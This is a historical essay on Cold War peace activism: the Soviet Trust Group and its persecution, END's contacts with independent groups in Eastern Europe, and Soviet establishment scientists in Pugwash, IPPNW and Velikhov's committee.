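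Aleksandr Shatravka, a worker, had much less protection than the Moscow scientists. In July 1982 he and Vladimir Mishchenko collected 15 signatures for a version of the appeal at a timber works in Siberia, and the police arrested them the next day for slandering the Soviet system. Shatravka received a three-year sentence. In a letter that reached the group in August 1984, he wrote that guards and favoured prisoners at his camp in Kazakhstan beat him for failing to meet his quota of nets, and that he had attempted suicide there. The letter appears in the Group for Establishing Trust's *Return Address* (1984), a bulletin that Batovrin edited in New York.

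The state also removed members by letting them emigrate. The Ostrovskys, who had first applied in 1978, suddenly received permission to leave in July 1982, a month after the group began. Batovrin and his wife went to New York in 1983. A year later, *Members of Trust Group visit Ontario* (Spencer, 1984) reported that they were visiting Canadian peace groups as exiles. The Fleishgakkers left in November 1984 after what the group called a strong suggestion from the authorities.

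In December 1982 twelve experts surveyed the members and tried to explain the pattern of repression in a "correlational analysis" for a seminar of the Group for Monitoring Soviet Law, another unofficial body. They concluded that the KGB treated Jewish members worst, followed by people who were stubborn in conversation. A group of about 15 people is too small for much statistical analysis, but members reported a good deal of anti-Semitic abuse. The experts also suggested that Andropov had ordered the imprisonments that November, though their only evidence was what KGB officers had told members.

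### How many people it had

Estimates of the group's size measure different things and do not always agree.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 1982 | The group | 38 signatures on the appeal |
| 4 July 1982 | The group | 170 signatures |
| Late July 1982 | Members at the Medvedkovs' flat | 300 signatures, mostly from students |
| September 1982 | Ostrovsky, in New York | At least 500 signatures |
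| October 1982 | The group | 900 signatures and about 1,000 supporters |
| September 1983 | Three members, in an open letter | "thousands of adherents" |
| June 1985 | The group | 11 core members and 1,000 supporters in Moscow |

Nobody outside the group could check these numbers. According to one of the group's own reports, the KGB took a complete list of signatories on 20 July 1982 with only 100 names on it, fewer than the group had claimed two weeks before. The group stopped counting signatures at 900. The 1983 claim of thousands is the hardest to accept, because the three members were asking an official committee to work with them and so had a reason to make the movement sound large. They also did not say what made someone an adherent. The 1985 figure comes from *Soviet peace activist freed* (The Press, 1985).

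The group's core numbered 15 or 16 people in the first year. In October 1982 there were also groups in Leningrad, Odessa and Novosibirsk. Seven people signed the Odessa group's proposals. A nuclear physicist was the only person to sign the first appeal from Novosibirsk, and seven people signed another a year later. These groups were more like circles of friends than branches, though printing a home address under such a document took some courage.

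When asked why the group had so few members, Batovrin said that if Zhukov were in a psychiatric hospital and his deputy in prison, the official committee would have 15 members too. The best evidence for his explanation comes from the captured list. The KGB pressed nearly all of the roughly 100 signatories to withdraw, and KGB officers apparently told the group that no more than 25 had done so. If that is right, most signatories meant it, though this does not show how many others would have signed if it had been safe.

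### Would-be emigrants

The most common doubt about the group concerned its refuseniks, people the state had refused permission to emigrate. According to Ostrovsky, about half of the eleven founders were refuseniks. Western correspondents in Moscow suspected that the group was a way to leave the country sooner. A British geographer who saw Medvedkov in June 1982 came away thinking he "just wanted out". Another colleague spent two long evenings with him that month and heard nothing about a peace campaign.

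Reitman was franker than most about the charge, telling an interviewer in 1983 that it was partly true. When he joined, he cared more about leaving than about peace, but that had since reversed. He also admitted that he would never have joined if he had not been a refusenik, because five years earlier he still had an academic career to lose. By his account, the number of refuseniks in the group reflects who had little to lose by speaking in public more than what they wanted.

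Some members turned down chances to leave. Rozenoer announced that he had dropped his application, and Reitman asked the authorities to postpone his. KGB officers offered Anatoly Vasilevsky, who had signed the appeal, a favourable decision on his visa if he withdrew his signature, and he refused. But the Ostrovskys had waited four years for a visa and received one a month after they began causing trouble for the authorities, so a refusenik could reasonably have hoped that joining the group would help. Motives were probably mixed and changed over time. The suspicion that members joined to get visas does not fit well with Radzinsky, who went to prison, or with the later members who did not want to emigrate.

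The second doubt was whether the group represented anyone. Its members said in January 1983 that they had never claimed to express any opinion but their own. The marchers Stead accompanied through the Soviet Union found that people feared war intensely but worried more about food and housing than about SS-20 missiles. Ostrovsky thought the memory of the German invasion made people want both peace and a strong army. The Trust Group's belief that ordinary people should help negotiate disarmament was probably a minority view, though nobody could campaign for it freely or ask the public about it.

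END also had doubts. News of the group had arrived through the Western press and sometimes through sources hostile to the peace movement, and END wondered whether Cold War propagandists were using the group. In the introduction to Stead and Grunberg's pamphlet, END asked how else a new group could have got its message out, and pointed out that the "provocation" had begun with harassment by the Soviet authorities. Tolerating a dozen scientists with a plan for exchanging children would have done the authorities very little harm.

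### A more openly political group

After the early members left or went to prison, younger people took over much of the work, and the group began to test the limits of the law. In August 1984 it planned a peace march through the suburbs of Moscow, with rock music, an art exhibition and speeches on nuclear war. About 400 people said they wanted to come. The police arrested 36 organisers on 3 August and nearly 50 people at a seminar on Hiroshima five days later, and the march never took place.

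That month the group also proposed that the Soviet Union and the United States withdraw their armed forces from all other countries. Any troops still abroad after an agreed period would count as an armed intervention. The wording was even-handed, as before, but Soviet troops were then fighting in Afghanistan and stationed across Eastern Europe, so the group was asking its own government to give up its hold on its allies. This was a bigger demand than any in the first appeal.

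Moscow State University expelled Nikolai Khramov, a journalism student, in 1984 for his part in the group. When he received his call-up papers, he wrote an open letter to the defence minister refusing to serve on principle. On 24 October the authorities seized him in the street and flew him to a base in the Soviet Far East, where he refused to hold a weapon. He spent four months in detention and under investigation. The army then discharged him for poor eyesight, the same reason it had exempted him before he was seized.

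Batovrin's bulletin, *Return Address: Moscow*, published three issues in 1984 and 1985 and brought this news to English-speaking readers. Inside the Soviet Union, the group spread to new cities but lost old members. The archive entry *Group "Trust" ("Movement for the establishment of trust between East and West")* lists people in Leningrad, Kuibyshev, Lvov and Riga, as well as appeals up to 1987.

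By then Gorbachev's reforms had made independent politics less dangerous, and members had less reason to limit themselves to the subject of trust. Evgenia Debryanskaya, a Moscow member, helped found the Democratic Union in 1988, which openly called itself an opposition party. In 1989 Khramov helped start the Radical Association for Peace and Freedom, according to the same archive entry. The Trust Group seems to have ended that year because its members had moved on to more outspoken organisations.

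### What it achieved

The group's clearest success was meeting foreigners without official supervision. Stead and Grunberg talked to five members in July 1982 while KGB men waited outside in cars. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing 269 people, several Western countries suspended flights to Moscow. The group urged peace campaigners to come anyway and held meetings with visitors almost every day. At one seminar, members and Canadian visitors compared ideas for converting arms factories to civilian work. The Canadians had not expected anyone in the Soviet Union to have similar ideas.

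The group also helped Western campaigners answer critics at home. END and CND protested to Brezhnev about the arrests, and sixteen American organisations signed a joint appeal for Batovrin's release. These protests made it hard for critics to call the organisations servants of Moscow. But Reagan cited the same arrests as proof of Soviet hypocrisy. The group openly wanted friendlier relations, yet its persecution gave Americans another reason to distrust the Soviet government.

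Publicity may have shortened some people's confinement. END thought Batovrin had left hospital "perhaps" because of protests from abroad, and Medvedkova's suspended sentence followed an international campaign. The KGB gave no reasons, so nobody can be sure. The protests did not save Radzinsky or Shatravka. Reporters made members famous but mostly wrote about their arrests, and Batovrin complained that the press was more interested in the KGB's work than in the group's.

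No one has shown that the group affected Soviet weapons policy. Reitman wondered whether it was a coincidence that both governments had begun to speak more often of trust, and other members noted that Zhukov had called for a ban on nuclear tests three months after the group did. But Moscow had supported a test ban, at least in public, since long before the group existed.

The Trust Group was independent of the state and well known abroad, and its members took great personal risks. Its criticism of its own government was weaker, at least until 1984, because it blamed both sides equally and avoided naming Soviet weapons. Its refusal to accuse anyone did not gain it access to decision-makers. On 4 August 1983, ten members with academic degrees wrote to Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who headed an official committee of Soviet scientists against nuclear war, and offered to contribute to his meetings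 with Western campaigners. He did not reply. The Medvedkovs and the physicist Viktor Blok soon received orders to leave Moscow on business trips they considered pointless.

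## Independent groups in Eastern Europe and the Western campaigners who sought them out

Western campaigners also looked for allies in East Germany, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland, where some independent groups were larger than the Trust Group and had more effect on their own countries. Most of the British visitors came from END, which had an unusual theory of how the arms race would end.

### Détente from below

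END began with an appeal in April 1980. Its founders refused to divide the blame between the two blocs, because "guilt lies squarely upon both parties". They asked the Soviet Union to stop producing the SS-20 and the United States not to station its new missiles in Western Europe, and they wanted Europe free of nuclear weapons "from Poland to Portugal". Many disarmament groups could have agreed to those demands, but END's founders also promised to defend the right of all citizens, East or West, to join the campaign. They asked supporters to act "as if a united, neutral and pacific Europe already exists" and to be loyal to each other instead of to either bloc.

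The historian E. P. Thompson, a founder of European Nuclear Disarmament (END), thought the Cold War would end only if citizens in both halves of Europe pressed their governments. He hoped that the peace movement in the West and the freedom movement in the East would recognise each other as "natural allies". Supporters called this "détente from below", to distinguish it from the détente, or easing of tension, that governments had negotiated in the 1970s. It could work only if people in Prague and Moscow were free enough to press their governments, so END had practical as well as moral reasons to care about civil rights there.

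Mary Kaldor, another founder, later gave a less flattering account. According to Burke, she recalled that the link between peace and human rights was at first a "formality", included to establish the peace movement's integrity. In other words, the founders wanted to answer the charge that the movement was one-sided. Once they had made the promise, they felt obliged to keep it.

For about eighteen months, the Western campaigners found almost nobody in Eastern Europe to work with independently of the governments there. When Thompson and his wife Dorothy took the appeal to Prague in the summer of 1980, human rights activists received them coolly. A Czech who used the pseudonym Václav Racek wrote to Thompson that totalitarian states were bound to be aggressive and that the peace movement should support the armed forces of the Western democracies. The dissident Soviet writer Roy Medvedev signed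 the appeal but told Thompson that an independent peace movement was impossible in the Soviet Union.

From August 1980 the independent trade union Solidarity led a vast national movement in Poland, and scores of its activists were free to talk to visitors, but END made little effort to talk to them. Burke found no article in the first seven issues of END's bulletin about what Solidarity meant for the campaign. Thompson later explained that Solidarity was keeping defence and foreign policy off its agenda because they were too sensitive, and END had not wanted to intervene. Burke suspects that END was also wary of a huge, unpredictable movement that had shown no interest in missiles. If so, END was more selective about which free citizens it approached than its appeal implied.

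### Four countries

The ruling parties of the Soviet bloc claimed a monopoly on public activity, so an independent group could survive only if something made it awkward to suppress. That protection differed from country to country.

In East Germany, the Protestant Church hosted independent peace activism because it had some autonomy and could lend its buildings. The state had introduced compulsory military training in schools in 1978, and from 1980 the churches held an annual ten days of discussion and services about peace. In January 1982 Robert Havemann, a veteran of the opposition, and Rainer Eppelmann, an East Berlin pastor, issued the Berlin Appeal. They wanted a nuclear-free zone in Europe, the withdrawal of "occupation troops" from both German states, less military influence on daily life, and the right to discuss these issues in public. More than 2,000 East Germans eventually signed.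 On 13 February, the anniversary of the bombing of Dresden, 5,000 young people filled one of the city's churches to talk about peace.

Many of them wore a badge that showed a man hammering a sword into a ploughshare, with the words "Swords into Ploughshares". The design came from a sculpture that the Soviet Union had given to the United Nations, but the police still moved against people who wore it. The church could do little for people once they were outside. In January 1988 the state arrested about 70 peace, ecology and human rights activists and would-be emigrants after a small demonstration in East Berlin. Several had not been there, and under severe pressure they agreed to leave the country for a time. The East German security service, the Stasi, also had at least one informer in END's working group on Germany.

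The Peace Group for Dialogue in Hungary, which students and other young people joined in the autumn of 1982, depended on official tolerance. Ferenc Kőszegi, one of its founders, had read Thompson and Kaldor, and his programme was close to END's. He opposed both the Pershing II and the SS-20 and wanted a nuclear-free Europe. He kept the group apart from Hungary's political opposition, hoping for a middle way between it and the state.

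For several months this worked. That November, Kaldor and Mient Jan Faber, of the Dutch churches' peace council, spoke to about 150 people at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. Two days later 300 to 400 people came to the group's first public meeting, held on the premises of the official Peace Council. In May 1983 about 400 supporters joined an official peace march with their own banners. But the authorities had already begun refusing members visas, and the party newspaper had warned that no "oppositional" peace movement would be tolerated. In July the police broke up the group's international peace camp and deported thirteen Western campaigners, including women from Greenham Common. The group dissolved after about ten months in existence. Some former members started a new club under the Peace Council.

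Peace campaigners in Czechoslovakia had no tolerant government or strong church behind them, so Charter 77, a human rights group founded in 1977, relied on treaties and its reputation abroad. Its members held the government to commitments it had signed, above all the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states accepted Europe's existing borders and promised to respect civil rights. This gave them a legal argument but little physical safety. Ladislav Lis, who had done much to promote the exchange with Western campaigners, went to prison for fourteen months in 1983 for distributing the group's literature and then spent years under police supervision.

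In March 1985 a group of Charter 77 signatories issued the Prague Appeal, which proposed nuclear-free and neutral zones, the withdrawal of American and Soviet troops from Europe, and the right of Germans to decide whether to unite their two states. Almost nobody in European politics would discuss the last two proposals. In their covering note, Dienstbier, Kantůrková and Šustrová (1985) described the appeal as a letter to the peace congress due to meet in Amsterdam that summer. They offered it as a draft for discussion and invited criticism from anywhere in Europe.

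Poland's Freedom and Peace began a month later, in April 1985, after a student named Marek Adamkiewicz refused to take the military oath. The group campaigned against the oath and for an alternative to military service, and after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 it also campaigned on environmental issues. It had no formal members, only "participants" who signed documents and demonstrated openly. The historian Padraic Kenney, whom Burke cites, put their number at 200 to 500. Participants quickly got news of each protest to Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station that many Poles listened to, so even a small protest could reach a national audience. Poland's large opposition and its Catholic Church also made it easier for them to operate, and in May 1987 they held a three-day seminar in a Warsaw church with about 200 Poles and 50 Western campaigners. The authorities refused visas to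 Kaldor and two other British campaigners but did not stop the event.

| Country and group | Indication of size | Main demands | Source of protection | State response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany: Berlin Appeal, Swords into Ploughshares | Over 2,000 signatures; 5,000 at one meeting | Nuclear-free zone, foreign troops out, less militarism | Protestant Church | Arrests, informers, pressure to leave |
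| Hungary: Dialogue | 300 to 400 at public events | Nuclear-free Europe, no Pershing II or SS-20 | Official tolerance | Visa refusals, then a crackdown within a year |
| Czechoslovakia: Charter 77 | A cross-section of signatories behind the Prague Appeal | Human rights, troops out, an end to the blocs | Treaties and reputation abroad | Prison and police supervision |
| Poland: Freedom and Peace | 200 to 500 participants | No military oath, alternative service, environment | Church, wider opposition, radio | Arrests and harassment, some concessions |

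These numbers are not directly comparable, because attending a church meeting was much easier than signing a petition. But Dialogue, whose programme was closest to END's, was also the shortest-lived group. Freedom and Peace did far better, and Kenney credits it with winning significant concessions from the Polish government. Lynne Jones, a British doctor and END member who knew its participants well, thought nuclear weapons were always a secondary issue for them.

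### Havel's objection

The playwright Václav Havel, a prominent member of Charter 77, had left prison in 1983 after four years. In *The anatomy of a reticence*, Havel (1985) tried to explain to Western campaigners why people like him answered them so guardedly. One reason was that the word "peace" had lost all its content in the Soviet bloc after decades of official slogans, as Wade (1986) summarises the essay in *A Czech View of the Western Peace Movement*. A Western peace banner could therefore remind a Czech of his own government.

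Havel also distrusted talk of peace that left out human rights. Charter 77 had made the same argument, which it called the indivisibility of peace, in documents from 1981 onwards. Its members wrote that guaranteeing peace between states required ending "violence and injustice within states". This went further than END's appeal, whose signatories had promised only to defend people's right to take part in the campaign. Charter 77 considered respect for human rights a condition of lasting peace and would work only with those who accepted this.

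The strongest version of this claim is hard to defend, because democracies have also started wars and the Soviet Union agreed to give up its SS-20s while it was still a one-party state. A weaker version is much more plausible. A government that can jail anyone who questions its weapons can also hide a broken promise more easily, so agreements with it are riskier. On that view, human rights help disarmament last, but the two sides need not settle their disputes over human rights before they disarm.

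END had accepted much of Havel's case before he published the essay. In 1982 Thompson wrote on its behalf that peace and freedom were indivisible, and in March 1984 END told Charter 77 that a lasting peace would need the "democratic transformation of Europe". Campaigners from both blocs then drafted a joint statement, *Giving Real Life to Helsinki Accords*, in 1985 and 1986. They rejected the idea that the West should "buy" a lasting détente by playing down human rights, and argued that a setback to either détente or human rights would damage the other. By the end of the decade, according to Kaldor, participants in these exchanges mostly agreed that democracy in Eastern Europe was the best way to end the Cold War, and that détente and disarmament were the best conditions for achieving democracy.

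Other Western campaigners disagreed. West Germany's Social Democrats thought disarmament should be kept separate from the question of democracy in the East, and Ken Coates of the Russell Foundation was unhappy with Freedom and Peace for the same reason. The group seemed to him to make Western disarmament conditional on political change in Poland, and he thought this put the group outside the European peace movement.

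The hardest letters for END to answer came from Poland. KOS, an underground opposition group, wrote in 1983 that the most dangerous militarism was Soviet. The following year it compared END's appeal to the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Janusz Onyszkiewicz, Solidarity's spokesman, pointed out that the Western movement had appeared only when NATO planned its missiles, not when the Soviet Union began to deploy SS-20s. Mitterrand made the same complaint about one-sided pacifism, but Western campaigners could not dismiss Onyszkiewicz as a defender of NATO governments. A campaign that looks for allies independent of their own governments has to accept that some will take its opponents' side.

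### The women's march of 1982

After the women's march from Copenhagen to Paris in 1981, critics told the Scandinavians to go to Moscow instead, and they did. The journalist Jean Stead and the marcher Danielle Grunberg each describe what happened (Stead and Grunberg). In November 1981, a group of Norwegians got permission for a march from Fyodorov, a polar explorer who was president of the Soviet Peace Committee. He then died, and when five of the women arrived in Moscow in February, the march seemed to be off. His successor, Yuri Zhukov, revived it just as they were about to go home.

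The slogans were the easiest part to negotiate. Both sides accepted "No to nuclear weapons in Europe, East and West", which was more even-handed than the committee's usual statements. But the Russians would not let the march end in Moscow, because this would look like "a direct threat to the Soviet Government". It would end in Minsk instead. They also wanted to link it to their own march from Moscow to Vienna. The women refused, and the Russians appeared to give way.

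About 250 women and 20 men set out from Stockholm in July 1982 and covered some 3,000 miles in three weeks, mostly by train and boat. Five senior members of the Soviet committee travelled with them and had trouble with the marchers' habits, such as holding long meetings about every detail. The Danes refused to have a leader, so the committee's secretary, Grigory Lokshyn, had nobody to negotiate with. In Leningrad a large crowd joined the marchers, and older women wept at the sight of the banners. Grunberg found that conversation rarely went further than saying that everyone wanted peace and that Soviet weapons were for defence. The crowd in Moscow was smaller, and there were more plain-clothes police.

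The Trust Group had hoped to join the march, but two of its members were in detention when it arrived. Eva Nordland, one of the Norwegian organisers, suggested a meeting, and committee members told her it might be possible. Lokshyn called the group drunks and provocateurs working for the CIA. The marchers were tired and short of time, and it was very important to them to stay neutral on everything except nuclear weapons, so they decided not to seek a meeting. Grunberg went anyway, with Stead and a Dutch journalist. The Trust Group gave them a declaration for the marchers, which began, "it is not enough to meet on the streets."

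Stead told the Peace Committee about the visit, and some of the Scandinavians thought the committee's attitude changed completely from that day. Guards appeared in the hotel and on station platforms. When women flew in to join the march, officials held them up for three hours while searching their luggage. In Minsk they stopped three young pacifists from joining. The organisers turned a trip to the war memorial at Khatyn into an official visit. The Nazis had burned villages there, but foreigners easily confused the name with Katyn, the site of the Soviet massacre, and some marchers sat down and refused to go. Meanwhile a Soviet newspaper reported that the women were continuing to Vienna, in breach of the agreement.

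Stead called the march a success because it had offered unconditional friendship, but she thought its main failure was not meeting the Trust Group. The march let many Soviet citizens see independent foreign campaigners for the first time. It could not have crossed the country without official help, but that help gave the committee leverage over it. Zhukov soon told END that more than 200,000 Soviet people had joined along the route, and cited this as evidence that the Soviet movement was free. He would have found that claim harder to make if the marchers had visited the people he was ignoring.

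### Medvedkova before the committee

Ann Pettitt and Karmen Cutler took the opposite approach ten months later, in May 1983, when they went to Moscow with Jean McCollister, who had already met members of the Trust Group. Pettitt and Cutler had organised the 1981 march from Cardiff to Greenham Common that led to the peace camp, as the group Women for Life on Earth. *From Greenham common to red square*, a 2022 article on their campaign, traces the Moscow trip to hecklers at British protests who shouted "go and tell it to the Russians".

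They expected the Soviet Peace Committee to use them for propaganda because they were famous for opposing American missiles. They agreed to meet it partly because Pettitt thought they would not get visas otherwise. On the flight they made friends with Moscow correspondents of the *Observer*, *The Times* and *The New York Times*. In Moscow they talked to people in parks and had a picnic with the Trust Group while, as Pettitt remembered it, KGB men tried to hide behind trees.

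The committee arranged to film its meeting with the women for broadcast, hoping to show that Soviet defence policy had support abroad. The three arrived with a fourth woman, whom they introduced as Olga Medvedkova of the Trust Group. Oleg Khakhardin, the committee's vice-chairman, angrily called her a criminal and walked out. Pettitt later reported that the women who remained then discussed a larger visit planned for September. They told the committee that they would need free time and free contacts for anyone in Britain to believe what they said afterwards.

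Before the women flew home, border guards searched them at length and confiscated a diary. The Soviet authorities then refused permission for the September trip, a 17-day visit planned for about thirty women. Cutler wrote to official Soviet bodies that the British public would not find her group credible unless it was seen as independent. Most of the women eventually got visas and went in small groups during 1983 and 1984, but Pettitt was not among them.

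The meeting was a very effective test of the committee, because one guest was enough to show that the committee would not sit in a room with an independent Soviet campaigner. But Medvedkova risked much more than the British women did. The Trust Group and Western campaigners believed that the assault charge against her that December was punishment for the meeting. This is plausible but uncertain, since seven months had passed and she had annoyed the authorities in other ways.

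Her British friends campaigned hard for her. Women occupied the Soviet embassy in London for a vigil until the police carried them out feet first, and 70 to 80 people protested outside on 5 February 1984. Even Margaret Thatcher wrote, in a reply to the Trust Group, that ordinary people everywhere should be able to voice their opinions on war and peace. The group was convinced that this pressure helped keep her out of prison, but *From Greenham common to red square* leaves whether it did to future research.

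### Officials, independents or both

END's policy was to talk to both officials and independent groups. Its supporters wanted to change what governments did, so they could not ignore officials, and they hoped to persuade them to leave independent groups alone. They had some reason for this hope in Hungary, where the official Peace Council had lent Dialogue its premises. Of the 21 reports on visits to Hungary in END's archive, 13 record a meeting with the council. In Poland and Czechoslovakia, END avoided the official committees for most of the decade because it might have lost the opposition's trust by meeting them.

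Other groups rejected this compromise. Coates and many trade unionists and party politicians wanted a nuclear-free zone in Europe, and thought the governments in power were the ones that could agree to it. Campaigners in West Berlin, by contrast, considered the independent groups their only real partners. The two camps met every year at the END Convention, a large international conference separate from the British group.

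The dispute came to a head at the convention in Perugia, Italy, in July 1984. That February, three members of the organising committee from West Berlin had accused their colleagues of giving "covert priority" to official bodies for fear of provoking them. The day before the convention, activists learned that the official peace committees were coming but that 59 independent East Europeans had been unable to get permission to travel. At the opening session, protesters tied red cloths over their mouths and climbed on to the stage with placards naming the missing groups, including Charter 77, Swords into Ploughshares, Solidarity and the Moscow Trust Group. Some of the 1,200 participants applauded. Coates, who was chairing, also received hearty applause when he asked the protesters to leave on the grounds that such a demonstration did not serve dialogue.

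One of the protesters later said they had objected only to the absence of everyone else, not to the officials' presence. But the conference organisers in Italy could not issue exit visas to Czechs, so they could hear either officials alone or nobody from the East. Inviting officials only if independents could come too would have been consistent, but it would have let the Soviet bloc's governments prevent any conversation by refusing independents exit visas.

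After Perugia the protesters set up the European Network for East-West Dialogue, which worked with independent groups and largely ignored official ones. Several people in British END wanted to join it. Thompson strongly opposed this and in February 1985 threatened to leave. He thought the network would talk only to a few intellectuals who already wrote with Western readers in mind, and that it might expose people to their security services. He also feared that END would lose its influence over the much larger CND. Nancy Wood, who convened END's group on Czechoslovakia, replied that it was hard to see whom else they could approach in such a closed society. END stayed out of the network but sent observers.

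The argument resumed in 1987, when the convention met in Coventry. Coates persuaded the organisers to invite the ruling communist parties because he thought Gorbachev's disarmament policy deserved a warm response. He objected to letting a speaker from Freedom and Peace address the closing session, but lost the vote, and Konstanty Radziwiłł spoke. Lynne Jones also welcomed Gorbachev's reforms, but argued that reform goes far only when people press for it from below.

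On the whole, the evidence favours talking to both officials and independent groups, provided the officials cannot decide whom else one meets. Officials could grant visas and pass messages upwards, but only the independents could tell a sceptical British audience that some people in the East opposed the SS-20.

### What the contacts did for Western campaigns

Burke has made the most thorough attempt to judge END's record. He used the papers of END and CND and interviewed about thirty participants from both halves of Europe. He had been involved in END's work and wrote a report for it in 1987 on the convention's organising committee, so one might expect him to be generous. He asks whether END built the continent-wide movement its founders wanted. He does not try to say whether it helped to end the Cold War, which he thinks is very hard or impossible to establish.

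He concludes that it partly succeeded. END helped start a real exchange between citizens of the two blocs, which by 1990 had led to a lasting international organisation, the Helsinki Citizens' Assembly. But the Western participants mostly came from small groups on the edge of their own movements. END itself never had more than 600 members, which left its activists free to do controversial work but short of money and ways to reach the public. CND, which had far more members, was only ever marginally involved with the independents and put more effort into talking to officials.

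END's clearest effect at home was on CND's position. Burke concludes that without END, CND would have been "markedly more pro-Soviet" and so less attractive to much of the British public. His claim can't be tested, but some evidence supports it. Several of END's founders were important figures in CND, and some CND leaders later said that END had influenced their thinking. Being able to cite people in the East also strengthened their case for criticising both sides.

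The contacts mattered in the East too, but not equally everywhere. Gábor Fodor, a law student in Budapest who later helped found the party Fidesz, said that visitors from END and its allies had influenced his political views. Gerd Poppe, who handled foreign contacts for an East German opposition group, recalled that other East Europeans were the group's main influence from the mid-1980s.

*From Greenham common to red square* examines whether the contacts changed the image of peace campaigners in Britain. It draws on interviews with Pettitt and Cutler, Pettitt's memoir, newspaper reports and the records of campaign groups. It does not count coverage across a sample of articles, so it can show how particular newspapers treated the women but not how common each kind of coverage was. Its reliance on memory is also a problem. The two women recalled learning at the airport that their September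 trip was off, but what they wrote at the time indicates that they already knew they had no visas and went hoping for a change of mind.

The women got favourable coverage chiefly when they embarrassed the Soviet Union. When they arrived in Moscow, *The Times* described their "conventional Greenham Common uniform of tee shirt, anorak and cropped hair". A week later, after the row over Medvedkova, it printed a photograph of them collecting signatures from Soviet women. The *Daily Mail*, though hostile to disarmament, gave a fairly even-handed account of the confiscated diary. Reporters who had met the women on the plane were the most likely to mention later that British campaigners supported the Trust Group. But few papers showed much interest in the women's view that both sides should disarm.

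The visit made it harder to call the women Moscow's stooges, since Soviet officials had searched their luggage. Pettitt could also tell the hecklers who wanted her to go to Moscow that she had been. The visit did much less for the case against cruise missiles, which began to arrive at Greenham that November. A reader of the *Daily Mail* could sympathise with the women over the diary and still conclude that a government like that was a good reason to have the missiles.

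Divisions within the peace movement also limited the benefit. Bruce Kent of CND reprimanded Pettitt and Cutler when they returned, and the *Daily Telegraph* reported the split. British supporters of the official Soviet committee wrote to *The Guardian*, complaining about the women's "brash behaviour" and repeating the official attendance figure for the Moscow peace rally. As Medvedkova's trial approached, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trust Group had appealed to Western peace movements for support "largely unsuccessfully".

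## Soviet scientists who worked from inside the system

END's members argued over whether to talk to Soviet officials or to independent groups, but some scientists in Moscow did not fit neatly into either category. These establishment scientists held state posts and had access to officials, and they also spoke in public or abroad about a danger. Unlike the Trust Group, they had the party's permission to meet foreigners, which they mostly used to discuss technical questions, such as how to check that a country was keeping to a treaty.

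### Pugwash and its dues

The oldest of these channels was the Pugwash conferences, founded by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Scientists were supposed to take part as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. This was hard for Soviet members, who relied on state support. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) cites a report that Mikhail Millionshchikov, head of the Soviet group, drafted in September 1972 for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He was trying to justify continued government support after fifteen years of conferences.

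An April 1980 request for permission to pay Pugwash dues went to the Central Committee's Secretariat. The request may have been routine, but it means the party could have ended Soviet membership by refusing.

American members also faced some restrictions. In the early 1960s the State Department barred members of one government advisory board from separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. But an American who disliked the rule could leave the board and continue those contacts.

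Pugwash was most useful for carrying ideas across the border. American members worked hard to persuade their Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous because they could weaken each side's ability to strike back, which deterred the other from attacking. A Soviet physicist could take this argument home without criticising his government in public. In 1972 the two governments strictly limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

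### The doctors

In 1979 the American cardiologist Bernard Lown asked a Soviet colleague, Evgeny Chazov, to help him start an international movement of doctors against nuclear war. According to Wittner's *Another Nobel Controversy* (2009), Chazov hesitated because he feared political trouble and losing a modern hospital he was building. He eventually agreed, and in late 1980 the two became co-chairs of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). By 1985 IPPNW had 135,000 members in 41 countries.

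The party supervised the Soviet side from the start. The Bukovsky Archive lists an eighteen-page file from April 1980 on how Soviet medical professionals should respond to an American appeal about nuclear war. In January 1981 the Central Committee agreed to preparations for a joint conference in Washington. IPPNW's German branch writes in *Was wir von Chazov lernen können* that Chazov took a great personal risk with his career. Party conservatives disliked his work, but he was the personal doctor of several ageing Soviet leaders, and Wittner thinks this protected him. His risk was real but much smaller than Batovrin's or Radzinsky's.

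The Nobel Foundation's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1986) records a rule that IPPNW would take no position on the specific policies of any government. The rule applied equally to both sides, but American doctors could criticise Reagan's missiles through other organisations, while Soviet doctors had none through which to criticise the SS-20. Soviet health workers gave the movement more than a million signatures. Shatravka had gone to prison for collecting 15, so the million signatures are mainly evidence that the movement's petition was safe to sign.

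### Velikhov's committee

The physicist Evgeny Velikhov was more involved with weapons than Chazov. He became a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences in 1978 and advised the Central Committee on high-technology weapons. Around 1980 he took part in a review of a plan to put missile interceptors into orbit. The committee rejected the plan as too costly and vulnerable. In a tribute, *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, four physicists who had worked with him (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the review prepared him for March 1983. That month Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from missiles, partly with weapons in space.

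Velikhov responded by organising the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. In its studies, the committee advised the Soviet Union not to copy Reagan's plan, because countermeasures would be a much cheaper way to defeat an American shield. It also appealed to foreign scientists. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a disarmament group founded by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project, replied warmly, and its leaders flew to Moscow that November. In December Velikhov and three colleagues testified at a US Senate forum on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet. The following June he criticised space weapons in the *Washington Post*.

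In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, on a visit to Britain. Gorbachev took power three months later, and Velikhov became a close adviser.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests. Reagan refused to join him, citing doubts about verification. Seismometers can detect the waves from an underground explosion, but small explosions are easier to identify from nearby, and Moscow had long resisted American demands for inspections on Soviet soil.

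Several people had the idea of putting seismometers around the test sites. The American seismologist Charles Archambeau designed such a network for an international group of legislators. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect explosions. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was working on a similar plan. At a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986, Cochran proposed that the Academy and the NRDC jointly run stations near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and the American one in Nevada. The two sides adopted his proposal.

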